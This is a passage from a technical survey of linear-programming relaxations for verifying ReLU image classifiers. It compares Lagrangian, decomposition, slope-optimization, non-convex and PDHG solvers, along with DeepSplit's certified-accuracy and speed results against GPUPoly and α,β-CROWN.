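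Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's claims. They attacked MIPVerify, which solves the exact mixed-integer formulation with Gurobi in double precision. They dimmed an image that the network classified robustly until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched for tiny changes that made the network misclassify it when actually run. They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five CPU and GPU implementations of the same network, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

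The slack in a relaxation gives some protection against rounding errors. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it made no false claims under this attack. However, when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they built one for which CROWN's claim was false on all five implementations. DeepSplit's LP bound is tighter than CROWN's, so it leaves less slack to absorb rounding errors.

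Most of DeepSplit's arithmetic doesn't have to be exact. A dual bound is valid however the solver found the multipliers, so errors in the projections, the Fourier transforms and the cached inverses affect only its tightness. The loop can run in single precision, and only the final evaluation needs care. In double precision, the worst-case error of the sum above falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹² times the sum of the absolute values. To make the result rigorous, the verifier can use directed rounding, which rounds every operation in the direction that keeps the bound valid. It must also round the products Wᵀβ and the pre-activation bounds this way, because a triangle that is even a rounding error too narrow may exclude a value the network can reach.

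That would prove the property for the network as a function on the real numbers. To cover the deployed program, the proof must also account for its rounding errors. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which inference implementations a sound verifier's results apply to, since a different convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate them. Exact rational arithmetic would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but the result would hold only for a network that also computes exactly, which the standard deep-learning libraries don't support. Quantized networks, which restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed numbers, can avoid this mismatch between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's.

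Software bugs are another risk. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with a verifier that produces a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The verifier splits ReLUs into cases. For each case without a counterexample, it records a vector of coefficients that combines the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. The proof must also justify every tightened bound the argument uses, which makes it very large. Removing unnecessary steps reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% across their benchmarks, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

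A repaired DeepSplit bound would need no case splits. Its certificate for one wrong class would be a single vector with one multiplier per hidden neuron, taking up half a megabyte in double precision for the CIFAR-10 network. A checker would recompute the bound from this vector and the weights, and would also have to verify the network's 124,928 pre-activation bounds. It can recompute these with directed rounding if they come from bound propagation. But if each comes from its own linear program, the proof needs a separate vector of multipliers for every pre-activation bound that the checker can't confirm with less computation.

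## Other methods for solving the same linear program

If DeepSplit stops early, the valid bound it can give depends only on its multipliers. The copies of the network's values only help find good multipliers, and several other methods need fewer copies or none. When they use the same triangle relaxations, all these methods are designed to find the same LP minimum. They differ in how they divide the network, how much work each step takes, and whether every step gives a valid bound.

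In this section, zₖ again stands for the pre-activations of layer k and hₖ for its ReLU outputs. The specification function is linear, J(zₘ) = cᵀzₘ.

### Multipliers on the network's own equations

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, start from the exact equations of the network, without replacing any ReLU by a triangle. They attach multipliers γₖ to the linear equations and δₖ to the activation equations and move both into the objective, which is called Lagrangian relaxation. Written as a minimization, the bound is the smallest value of

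cᵀ(Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ) + Σ γₖᵀ(zₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ δₖᵀ(hₖ − ReLU(zₖ)),

where both sums run over the hidden layers, h₀ lies in X, and every zₖ and hₖ stays within its known bounds. Call this value d(γ, δ). By weak duality, it is a lower bound on the true minimum for any multipliers.

Once the multipliers are fixed, no term couples the z and h variables, so the problem separates into small independent problems. Each hidden output has a single linear term, so its minimum is at one end of its range. Each pre-activation has the terms γz − δReLU(z), which are piecewise linear with a breakpoint at zero, so the minimum is at l, 0 or u. The input problem is to minimize a linear function over X.

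These three values of z correspond to the corners of the triangle, which all lie on the ReLU's graph. A linear function over the triangle also has its minimum at a corner, so the best multipliers give exactly the LP minimum, even though no triangle appears in the problem.

The limits on z and h also keep every minimum finite, so these multipliers need no repair, unlike DeepSplit's.

The method of Dvijotham and colleagues works with any activation function for which the one-dimensional problem is solvable. It also allows nonconvex input sets, as long as one can minimize a linear function over them. For example, the set of images an attacker can produce by changing at most five pixels, each by at most ε, is not convex, since the midpoint between two such images can differ from the original in ten pixels. DeepSplit's convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover this set, but one can easily minimize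 a linear function over it by changing the five pixels whose coefficients have the largest absolute values.

The method improves the bound by raising d step by step. Because d is concave but has kinks, where it has no gradient, the method uses a supergradient instead. For γₖ, the supergradient is zₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁ − bₖ, the amount by which the current minimizers violate the layer's equation. Each step adds a multiple of this violation to γₖ and updates δₖ in the same way.

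### One copy per pair of layers

Bunel and colleagues keep more of the network together. They start from the triangle relaxation and group each ReLU layer with the linear layer after it. The first linear layer forms a group with the input set. Neighbouring groups share only a vector of pre-activations, so each hidden zₖ gets two copies: zₖᴬ, the output of one group, and zₖᴮ, the input of the next. This is called Lagrangian decomposition. With one multiplier vector γₖ per consensus constraint zₖᴬ = zₖᴮ, the dual bound q(γ) is the minimum of

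cᵀzₘᴬ + Σ γₖᵀ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ),

where every group satisfies its own constraints. For fixed γ, the groups separate. Substituting the linear layer leaves a linear function of each neuron's z and h, and the minimum over a triangle is again at one of three corners.

The new dual has half as many multipliers, 62,464 instead of 124,928 for the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier sections. Bunel and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network

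q(γ) ≥ d(γ, δ) for every γ and δ.

The minimization for each hidden layer in d chooses z and h independently. If we only allow pairs with h = ReLU(z), the δ term vanishes and the problem becomes the one in q. Removing choices can't lower a minimum, so q is at least as large as d. The two are equal when δₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀγₖ₊₁, with γₘ = −c, because each h then has a coefficient of zero. For each γ, q therefore equals d with the best δ, so there is no need to search for δ.

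The network f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how much this can matter. When both entries of γ are ½, q is −0.5, the LP minimum. With the same γ, d is −4.5 if both entries of δ are 0, −2.5 if both are ½, and −0.5 only when both reach 1.

#### Supergradient steps

The supergradient of q is zᴮ − zᴬ, the difference between the copies. To compute it, the method multiplies by Wᵀ to get each neuron's coefficients, picks the best corners, and multiplies by W to get the outputs of each group. These are the operations of a backward and a forward pass, so convolutional layers can use standard convolution operations, and the method needs no matrix inverse. The same calculation also gives the value of q, which is a valid bound at every step.

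However, a step may make the bound worse. In the example, start with both multipliers at 0, where q = −1.5. If we break ties by choosing x = 0, the copies differ by 2 for each neuron. A step size of ¼ moves both multipliers to ½, the optimum, but a step size of ½ moves them to 1, where q = −3.5. Even from the optimum, a step of size ¼ can move the multipliers away, for example to ¾, where q = −2. The step size therefore has to shrink over time. In their tests of single bounds, Bunel and colleagues reduced it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

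#### The proximal version

Bunel and colleagues also add a penalty on the disagreement, as ADMM does:

cᵀzₘᴬ + Σ γₖᵀ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) + (ρ/2) Σ ‖zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ‖².

The method minimizes this function over all the groups, then adds ρ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ) to each γₖ. This is a proximal method on the dual. Each update maximizes q minus a penalty on how far γ moves, which avoids the erratic steps of the supergradient version.

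The squared terms connect neighbouring groups, so the minimization can no longer be done separately for each group. Alternating between the groups, as ADMM would, isn't enough to give closed-form updates, because each update would have to find the nearest point that satisfies both the triangles and the linear layer after them, whose weights mix all its input neurons. DeepSplit avoids this by adding another copy between the ReLU layer and the linear layer, so that each projection has its own formula.

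Bunel and colleagues instead use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm as an inner loop. It replaces the penalized objective with its linear approximation at the current point, minimizes that approximation over the constraints, and moves part of the way towards the minimizer. The coefficients of the approximation are γₖ + ρ(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ), the values the multipliers would have after their next update. Each inner step therefore solves the same corner problem as a supergradient step, with different multipliers. The new point lies between two feasible points, so it needs no projection. The objective is quadratic along the segment between them, so the best step length has a formula.

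The inner loop handles one layer at a time. In their experiments, Bunel and colleagues stopped it after two passes through the network, so the minimization is inexact, but the value of q is still a valid bound.

#### How the two duals compare in practice

Bunel and colleagues compared the methods on a small CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks, with ε = 12/255. They adjusted the numbers of iterations so that each iterative method took the same average time. The supergradient method gave consistently tighter bounds when applied to q than when applied to d. Solving for γ and δ on d and then evaluating q at that γ also tightened the bounds, but less than working on q throughout. The proximal version gave the tightest bounds on average.

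The three methods take different amounts of time per step. In a separate experiment with roughly equal running times, they made 260 steps on d, 160 supergradient steps on q, and 100 proximal steps. A supergradient step on q took about 1.6 times as long as a step on d, and a proximal step about 2.6 times as long. The slower steps each made enough extra progress to more than make up for their smaller number.

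Gurobi solved the linear program exactly but was far slower than the other methods. It ran on four CPUs while they ran on a GPU, so the difference in speed reflects both software and hardware. Stopping Gurobi early made the bounds much looser and saved comparatively little time, because each iteration of its dual simplex method takes a lot of computation. The dual methods can also process several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU.

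### Optimizing the slopes of bound propagation

Bound propagation can raise the same dual bound without storing copies of the variables. CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU from below by a line, h ≥ αz, with a fixed slope α. α-CROWN optimizes these slopes by computing a bound, differentiating it with respect to every slope, taking a gradient step, and clipping the slopes to [0, 1].

Each choice of slopes corresponds to a choice of multipliers. Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron whose output h has coefficient w, and let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of the upper line. This neuron contributes the smallest of γl, 0 and (γ + w)u to q.

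- If w is positive, set γ = −αw. The smallest value is 0, which is what the lower line contributes, since it has no constant term.
- If w is negative, set γ = −sw. The smallest value is −swl, which is w times the constant term of the upper line.

The CROWN bound therefore equals q at these multipliers. With fixed pre-activation bounds, optimizing the slopes can't raise the CROWN bound above the LP minimum. If the rest of the LP implies those pre-activation bounds, the best slopes attain the minimum.

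On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + ½) has a true minimum of 0, and both neurons are unstable. With slopes α₁ and α₂, bound propagation gives a lower bound equal to the minimum of α₁x + α₂(x + ½), which is −α₁ − α₂/2. If both slopes are 1, the bound is −1.5. A gradient step of size 1 changes the slopes to 0 and ½ and raises the bound to −0.25. The next step, after clipping, sets both slopes to 0 and gives the exact minimum.

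The slopes of different layers multiply one another, so the bound is generally not a concave function of all the slopes together, and gradient ascent may stop below the best value. Dvijotham and colleagues make the same point about the method of Wong and Kolter, which converts a convex dual problem into an unconstrained non-convex one. The dual used by Dvijotham and colleagues is concave, but its variables have no natural bounds. The slopes, in contrast, always lie between 0 and 1, and their starting values already give the CROWN bound.

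#### Improving the triangles as well

The LP treats its pre-activation bounds as fixed. Bound propagation computes these bounds itself, so it can also optimize the slopes it uses to compute them. Better slopes narrow the ranges of later neurons and shrink their triangle relaxations, so the final lower bound can exceed the minimum of the original LP.

Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + ½) from the last example, and let f = y − ReLU(y), where a stable neuron carries the first y to the output. Since y is never negative, f is always 0. Bound propagation with lower slopes of 1 gives y the range [−1.5, 2.5], so ReLU(y) is treated as unstable. The triangle relaxation of ReLU(y) then allows an output as high as 0.9375 at y = 0, and the LP's minimum is −0.9375. Solving this LP more accurately can't improve that bound. Changing the slopes to 0 raises the lower limit of y to 0, which makes the neuron stable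 and gives the exact bound of 0.

α-CROWN is still limited by the single-neuron convex barrier, so an LP that used the tightest pre-activation bounds the triangle relaxation can give would do at least as well. But computing those bounds requires solving two linear programs per neuron, whereas α-CROWN can improve all the bounds in the same gradient steps.

The main drawback is memory. The best slopes for one neuron's lower limit are not the best for another's, so each limit would ideally have its own set. That could require 2 × 512 × 61,952, or about 63 million, slopes for the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and 1.3 billion for the third convolution. Stable neurons don't need slopes, and groups of neurons can share them, but sharing gives looser bounds.

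### A non-convex version of the convex problem

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, also avoid storing copies, but they search over the values inside the relaxation. The triangle allows h to lie anywhere between ReLU(z) and the upper line s(z − l). They write

h = (1 − θ)ReLU(z) + θs(z − l),

with a separate θ between 0 and 1 for each neuron. Once x and all the θ are known, a forward pass computes everything else. The only remaining constraints are that x lies in X and each θ lies in [0, 1], so ordinary projected gradient descent works.

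If every θ stays at 0, each h equals ReLU(z), and the method becomes a standard gradient attack on the real network. The full method attacks the relaxed network, where the attacker can also raise each neuron's output towards the top of its triangle. The objective value at any step is an upper bound on the LP minimum. A backward pass supplies multipliers, which give a valid lower bound when combined with known limits on the hidden values. At every step, the gap between the two bounds limits how far the objective value can be from the LP minimum.

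In the two-neuron network, suppose the method starts at x = (0, 0) with both θ at ½. Both neurons output ½, and the objective is 1.5. The multipliers from the first backward pass already give the lower bound −0.5. If the slope of the ReLU at zero is taken as 0, a gradient step of size 1 moves x₁ to ½ and both θ to 1, which lowers the objective to 0. The next step moves x₁ to 1 and lowers the objective to −0.5. This equals the lower bound, so −0.5 is the LP minimum.

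The products of θ and z make the problem non-convex, but Bunel, Hinder and colleagues prove that it has the same global minimum as the convex problem. False local minima can occur only where the upper and lower limits on h meet, because changing θ there has no effect on h. For a ReLU, the limits meet at z = l and z = u. Bunel and colleagues give a modified algorithm that escapes these points, and report that their runs on a softplus network never entered the region where false minima can occur.

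The proofs assume that both limits are smooth functions of z, so they cover networks with softplus activations, a smoothed version of the ReLU, but not ReLU(z) itself, which has a kink. The two bounds can differ because of this kink. For ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1], the gradient of the ReLU is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. Using either value as the slope gives a lower bound of −0.5, although the minimum is 0.

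#### Why it needs few steps

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues use a simple example to show why many first-order methods are slow on deep networks. The problem is to maximize the last variable in a chain of n, where the first lies in [0, 1] and each later one lies between −1 and the variable before it. The solution sets all n variables to 1. If every variable starts at 0, the standard first-order methods they consider need at least n − 1 iterations before the first variable changes, because information travels only one link per iteration. DeepSplit has the same delay. The non-convex method uses backpropagation, which carries information through the whole chain at once, so with a large enough step it solves the problem in one iteration.

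The method was tested on three CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD attacks, with 100, 8,308 and 46,912 hidden units. On the ReLU versions, it needed an average of 18, 9 and 5 iterations, compared with 384, 500 and 284 for the method of Dvijotham and colleagues. Its bounds were tighter on all three networks. On the largest, it took 175 milliseconds per bound instead of 1.1 seconds.

The average bound on the attacker's objective for the largest network was about 1.5 million, which is useless for proving robustness. The test therefore shows how quickly the method solves a given relaxation, not how many images it can certify. The comparison also omits the decomposition q, which improves on the method of Dvijotham and colleagues. In theory, convergence could also be very slow on deep networks, because the curvature of the objective can grow exponentially with depth, which forces gradient descent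 to take tiny steps.

### General linear programming on GPUs

General GPU solvers such as PDLP raise the question of whether verification still needs its own algorithms. PDLP and its successors use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). Consider the linear program of minimizing cᵀv subject to Av = b and v ≥ 0, and let y hold the multipliers for the equations. One iteration is

v⁺ = max(0, v − τ(c − Aᵀy)),

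y⁺ = y + σ(b − A(2v⁺ − v)),

where τ and σ are step sizes. If variables have other limits, clipping to those limits replaces the maximum with 0. The method converges if τσ‖A‖² < 1, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

The only large operations in each PDHG iteration are one multiplication by A and one by Aᵀ. PDHG does not have to solve linear systems, as general ADMM solvers do, or store inverses, as DeepSplit does.

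The term 2v⁺ − v extrapolates beyond v⁺ in the direction v just moved. Without this extrapolation, the method can diverge. For example, suppose the only constraint is v = 3 and there is no objective, so the solution is v = 3 and y = 0. Starting from v = 2 and y = −2 with both step sizes at 0.2, one step reduces the distance to the solution from 2.24 to 2.16. If the second line uses v in place of 2v⁺ − v, the distance grows to 2.28 instead.

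#### Restarts and rescaling

The basic iteration is too slow for a general solver. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* reports that the basic iteration solved only 113 of 383 standard test problems to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴ within 100,000 iterations. A version with several improvements solved 371.

Restarting is one of PDLP's most important improvements to PDHG. PDHG's iterates tend to spiral around a solution, so their average is often much closer to it than the latest iterate is. PDLP restarts from the average when the average's error has fallen far enough. In theory, restarting makes the number of iterations grow in proportion to the problem's condition number instead of its square. Newer versions use the Halpern iteration, which pulls each iterate slightly back towards an anchor point, and they move the anchor at each restart.

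Preconditioning multiplies the rows and columns of A by positive numbers to make their sizes more even. This changes the units of the variables and constraints but not the solution. PDLP also adjusts the ratio of the two step sizes, which plays a role similar to ρ in ADMM. According to the overview, this ratio strongly affects performance, and the automatic rule for setting it is not always reliable.

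*H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) applies restarted Halpern steps to a larger system that can represent either an optimal solution or a proof that none exists. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, without simplifying the problems first, the solver handled all 383 test problems in an average of 1.9 seconds. cuPDLPx, an earlier GPU solver, handled 382 in 2.3 seconds on average. The commercial interior-point solver MOSEK, running on CPUs at a stricter tolerance, handled 382 in 10.1 seconds on average. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of slow cases.

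The ability to prove that an LP is infeasible adds little for a single verification problem, because running the network on any allowed input gives a feasible point. This ability can matter in branch and bound, where fixing several ReLUs to be on or off may leave no valid input.

#### Whether a general solver is enough

The LP for the CIFAR-10 network has about 15 million nonzero entries, which these solvers can handle. The overview reports results for 20 programs with more than 10 million nonzeros. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and without prior simplification, a restarted Halpern solver solved 19 of them in an average of 91 seconds, while Gurobi's interior-point method solved 18 in an average of 416 seconds. When Gurobi simplified the problems first, the averages fell to 17 seconds for the Halpern solver and 31 seconds for Gurobi. At 10⁻⁸, with the same simplification, Gurobi was faster, averaging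 33 seconds to the Halpern solver's 56.

These times are for other kinds of linear programs, so they are only a rough guide. If each of the nine programs for an image took 91 seconds, the image would take about 14 minutes. That is practical for a few images but not for a test set of 10,000, which would take about three months on one GPU.

Neither the overview nor Lu and Tang report a test on neural network verification. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tried an in-house PDHG solver on their verification problems, but it failed to converge within 100,000 iterations on the instances they tried, and they left it out of their results. This was before PDLP, and the basic method also failed on most of the general test problems, so the result is weak evidence about the current solvers. Their test of SCS, a general solver based on ADMM, shows that operator splitting alone doesn't make a solver fast on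 these problems. On the ReLU network with only 100 hidden units, SCS took about 170 seconds per bound, whereas an interior-point solver took 13.

A general solver also doesn't exploit some of the network's structure, such as the repeated weights of a convolution. Most solvers handle one program at a time, while a verifier has to solve many that share the same weights. MPAX, an implementation of PDLP, can solve batches, and a custom version of PDHG could compute the products with A and Aᵀ as convolutions. That version would also be network-specific, but simpler than DeepSplit.

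PDLP's stopping rule allows small violations of the constraints on the multipliers, so the dual value it reports may lie slightly above the LP minimum and therefore not be a valid lower bound. The verifier can subtract the largest effect these violations could have, as described earlier for DeepSplit. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 128,010 variables that each have a range of 1, this correction could lower the bound by up to about 0.09. That could be enough to lose a proof when the margin is small, so the tolerance affects how many properties the verifier can prove.

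The table compares the methods on the CIFAR-10 network, assuming that every hidden neuron is unstable:

| Method | How it divides the problem | Numbers it updates | Main work per step | Valid bound at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | Separates every linear map and activation | 124,928 multipliers | Multiplications by W and Wᵀ | Yes |
| Decomposition with supergradients | Keeps each ReLU layer with the next linear layer | 62,464 multipliers | Multiplications by W and Wᵀ | Yes |
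| Decomposition with proximal steps | Same groups, reconnected by the penalty | 62,464 multipliers, plus the copies | An inner Frank–Wolfe loop | Yes, by evaluating q |
| Bound propagation with optimized slopes | Keeps the network whole | 62,464 slopes, or more if it also improves the pre-activation bounds | One bound propagation and its gradient | Yes |
| Non-convex reformulation | Keeps the network whole | 62,464 values of θ and 3,072 pixels | A forward and a backward pass | Yes |
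| PDHG, after eliminating z | Separates variables from constraints | 65,536 variables and 187,392 multipliers | Multiplications by A and Aᵀ | Only after a correction |
| DeepSplit, before splitting convolutions | Separates every operation | 380,948 variables and 252,938 multipliers | A projection for each layer, using stored inverses | Only after a repair |

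## Bounds obtained for image classifiers

Chen and colleagues ran three experiments with DeepSplit on image classifiers, with results dating from 2021 and 2022. They measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared DeepSplit's speed with Gurobi's on MNIST, and bounded the outputs of a ResNet18. Only the CIFAR-10 experiment measured how many images the method can prove robust.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

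The CIFAR-10 network from the earlier sections has 62,464 hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples and then tried to verify all 10,000 test images at four values of ε. DeepSplit took about 9 seconds per image, or one second for each wrong class. At that rate, the whole test set takes 25 hours for each ε.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 1.5/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 2.5/255 |
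|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | 59.8 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Proximal method | 62.4 | 43.5 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| DeepSplit | 64.0 | 45.7 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| α,β-CROWN | 65.4 | 56.0 | 37.9 | 19.9 |

The linear bounds come from bound propagation. The proximal method is by Bunel and colleagues, who published their code. The last row is for α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

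DeepSplit's certified accuracy is 4.2, 8.9, 6.3 and 2.2 percentage points higher than that of the linear bounds. At ε = 1.5/255, that is 890 more images. These gains are consistent with the finding of Salman and colleagues that solving the LP exactly raised the provable ε only slightly. Certified accuracy falls so steeply with ε that a small gain in provable ε certifies many more images. If we interpolate between the columns, the linear bounds reach DeepSplit's 45.7% at about ε = 1.3/255, so DeepSplit tolerates changes about 15% larger at the same certified accuracy. At a certified accuracy of 19.5%, it tolerates changes about 7% larger.

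DeepSplit's lead over the proximal method is smaller, at 1.6, 2.2, 1.3 and 0.6 points. With the same triangles, both methods approach the same LP minimum, so they would certify the same images if they ran to convergence. DeepSplit may lead because it gets closer to the minimum in the time available. But it returns an objective value that may lie slightly above the LP minimum, whereas the proximal method's bound is valid at every step. Some of the 60 to 220 extra images could therefore be impossible to prove robust with the LP. Computing the repaired dual bound for these images would settle the question.

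α,β-CROWN leads DeepSplit by 1.4, 10.3, 18.4 and 14.4 points. Put another way, DeepSplit achieves 75% of α,β-CROWN's improvement over the linear bounds at the smallest ε, but only 46%, 26% and 13% at the larger ones. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN proves at least 1,840 images robust that DeepSplit leaves undecided.

Running DeepSplit for longer would not close this gap, because its converged bound can't exceed the LP minimum. A larger ε widens the pre-activation bounds, which makes more neurons unstable and enlarges their triangles. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that this also weakens methods that add branch and bound to linear relaxations. α,β-CROWN's certified accuracy falls from 65.4% to 19.9% over the same range.

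All these figures are for one network trained in one way. They don't show how the methods would rank on a network trained to have tight bounds, for which the linear bounds alone may be nearly sufficient.

### Speed on MNIST

To test speed, Chen and colleagues tightened the pre-activation bounds of their MNIST network with four hidden layers, using linear programs one layer at a time. DeepSplit took an average of 37.8 seconds per image on a GPU. Gurobi 9.1 took 275.9 seconds on a four-core CPU, or 7.3 times as long.

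Although this MNIST network has only 1,300 hidden neurons, DeepSplit spent four times as long on each image as on CIFAR-10. It took longer because full tightening involves 2,609 programs per image, compared with nine on CIFAR-10. Assuming both solvers handled all 2,609, Gurobi averaged 0.11 seconds per program and DeepSplit 0.014. However, DeepSplit can solve all the programs for a layer as one batch, so solving one program alone would take it much longer than 0.014 seconds.

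The ratio of 7.3 depends on the hardware as well as the algorithms. The programs within a layer are independent, so with perfect scaling about 30 CPU cores would match the GPU.

Gurobi's speed also depends on how it is run, and a well-tuned baseline could be much faster than one that solves each program from scratch. Programs for neurons in the same layer have the same constraints and differ only in the objective, so the simplex method can start each program from the corner where the previous one ended, which often saves many pivots. Giving each core its own program is also usually more efficient than putting all four cores on one.

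The two solvers also stop at different accuracies. Gurobi's default tolerances are 10⁻⁶, nominally much smaller than those Chen and colleagues used for DeepSplit on CIFAR-10, although the two sets measure different quantities and are not directly comparable. ADMM needs a lot of extra computation to reach higher accuracy. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, optimization researchers traditionally considered first-order methods unable to deliver high accuracy. PDLP has improved that reputation, but in 2026 Lu and Tang still found that their GPU solver fell behind competitors mainly at stricter tolerances. DeepSplit's advantage would therefore probably shrink if it had to match Gurobi's accuracy.

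The two averages also come from different samples of images. Images that leave more neurons unstable produce larger linear programs, so the average time depends on which images are sampled. Timing both solvers on the same images would remove this source of error. A comparison today should also include a general GPU solver such as PDLP, since a CPU solver is no longer the only practical alternative.

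### Output bounds for ResNet18

Chen and colleagues applied DeepSplit to a ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers and skip connections. At ε = 1/255, they computed 1,000 lower bounds and 1,000 upper bounds on its outputs and compared them with those of LiRPA, a bound propagation method for general network architectures. On average, DeepSplit improved the lower bounds by 31.61% and the upper bounds by 2.32%.

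These percentages measure improvement in the lower bounds and can't be converted into certified accuracy. Raising a lower bound from −100 to −68.39 is an improvement of 31.61%, but the bound is still negative and may prove nothing. Certifying an image requires a positive lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class.

Bounding each output separately is also a poor way to bound the correct class's lead over a wrong class. Suppose the correct class scores 5 + v and a wrong class scores 1 + v, where v depends on the input and ranges over [−3, 3]. The lead is always 4, but the scores range over [2, 8] and [−2, 4], so subtracting the wrong class's upper bound from the correct class's lower bound gives a lower bound of 2 − 4 = −2. Minimizing the difference directly, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, lets v cancel.

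The percentages also depend on the size of the original bounds. Tightening a bound by 3.16 is an improvement of 31.6% if the bound was −10, but only 2.3% if it was 136. The large difference between the two averages therefore doesn't show that DeepSplit tightened the lower bounds more in absolute terms. Adding the same constant to every output would change both averages without changing any predictions.

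The experiment shows that DeepSplit can run on a large network with skip connections and that its bounds differ noticeably from those of bound propagation. With the same pre-activation bounds, the LP minimum is at least as tight as the bound from bound propagation, so a converged run should give some improvement. It is unknown how many more images this would certify.

### GPUPoly on networks of up to a million neurons

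Chen and colleagues claim that no other method could handle a network of this size. Taken literally, this claim conflicts with their own comparison, in which LiRPA also produced bounds for the ResNet18. GPUPoly, a verifier released in 2020, had already certified images on larger networks. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) tested it on residual networks with up to 967,000 neurons.

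GPUPoly uses bound propagation with the same precision as CROWN. It propagates bounds back to the input from the hidden neurons as well as the output, which gives much tighter pre-activation bounds than interval arithmetic. The coefficients for a whole layer form a matrix with one row per neuron, and each step back through the network multiplies this matrix by another layer's weights. With n layers of up to N neurons each, the total work can grow as n²N³.

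Müller and colleagues reduce this work in two ways. First, GPUPoly stores only the coefficients of values that can affect a neuron. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, a neuron in the fourth convolution depends on a patch of at most 14 × 14 positions in the first convolution's output. With 32 channels, that is at most 6,272 of the layer's 32,768 values. GPUPoly stores such patches as small dense matrices, which a GPU can multiply efficiently. General deep-learning libraries don't exploit this pattern, and Müller and colleagues report that a GPU version of CROWN built on such a library ran out of memory on most of their networks.

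Second, GPUPoly stops working on a neuron once its bounds show that the neuron is stable, since tighter bounds would no longer help. If a matrix is still too large for the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes it a few rows at a time.

GPUPoly's results also account for rounding errors, which Chen and colleagues' experiments don't. GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval, rounds the endpoints outwards, and allows for any order of summation when the network runs. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

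Müller and colleagues tested the residual networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Certified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
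| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

DiffAI is a training method that makes a network easier to verify. The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of neurons, but verification took over 20,000 times as long for the one trained with PGD. DiffAI leaves few neurons unstable, so GPUPoly can usually stop early. When it can't, verifying an image takes far longer than the median. DiffAI also reduces ordinary accuracy, which is 37% for the DiffAI network and 82% for the PGD network. The often-quoted time of 34.5 milliseconds for a million neurons is therefore a poor guide to verification times for networks trained in other ways.

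The PGD-trained ResNet18 is the more demanding test of scale. GPUPoly certified 64.8% of the 1,000 images, but at an ε about half that of Chen and colleagues and with a median time of more than six minutes per image. These results disprove the broad claim that no other method could handle a ResNet18, but they don't show which method gives tighter bounds on one, because the networks and quantities measured differ.

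The narrower claim that DeepSplit was the first solver for the LP relaxation to handle a ResNet18 is more plausible, because GPUPoly doesn't solve the LP, and the largest network on which Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tested their non-convex solver had 46,912 hidden units. But this claim would cover only published experiments, not what the methods can do. The decomposition of Bunel and colleagues stores fewer numbers than DeepSplit and needs only standard network operations, so there is no obvious reason why an implementation that supports skip connections could not run on a network of this size.

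Training matters just as much for smaller networks. Müller and colleagues also tested a DiffAI-trained convolutional network with 62,000 neurons, about the size of Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. GPUPoly certified 26.5% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255, in a median time of 0.73 milliseconds. DeepSplit certified 5.5% on Chen and colleagues' network at less than a third of that ε, in about 9 seconds per image. These results don't show that GPUPoly is the tighter verifier, because they come from different networks. The DiffAI network classified only 46% of the unaltered images correctly, while the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' network must be at least 65.4%, because α,β-CROWN certified that percentage of images on it.

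### How pre-activation bounds affect the results

Every result in these experiments depends on the pre-activation bounds as well as on the solver. In the two-neuron network f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the exact pre-activation bounds are −2 and 2, and the LP minimum is −0.5. Suppose a faster method gives −3 and 3 instead. The upper sides of the triangles become h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 3)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 3)/2, so

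h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 3 ≤ 4,

and the LP minimum falls to −1.5. That is no better than the interval bound computed earlier. Every solver that reaches the minimum of this LP will return −1.5, however accurate it is.

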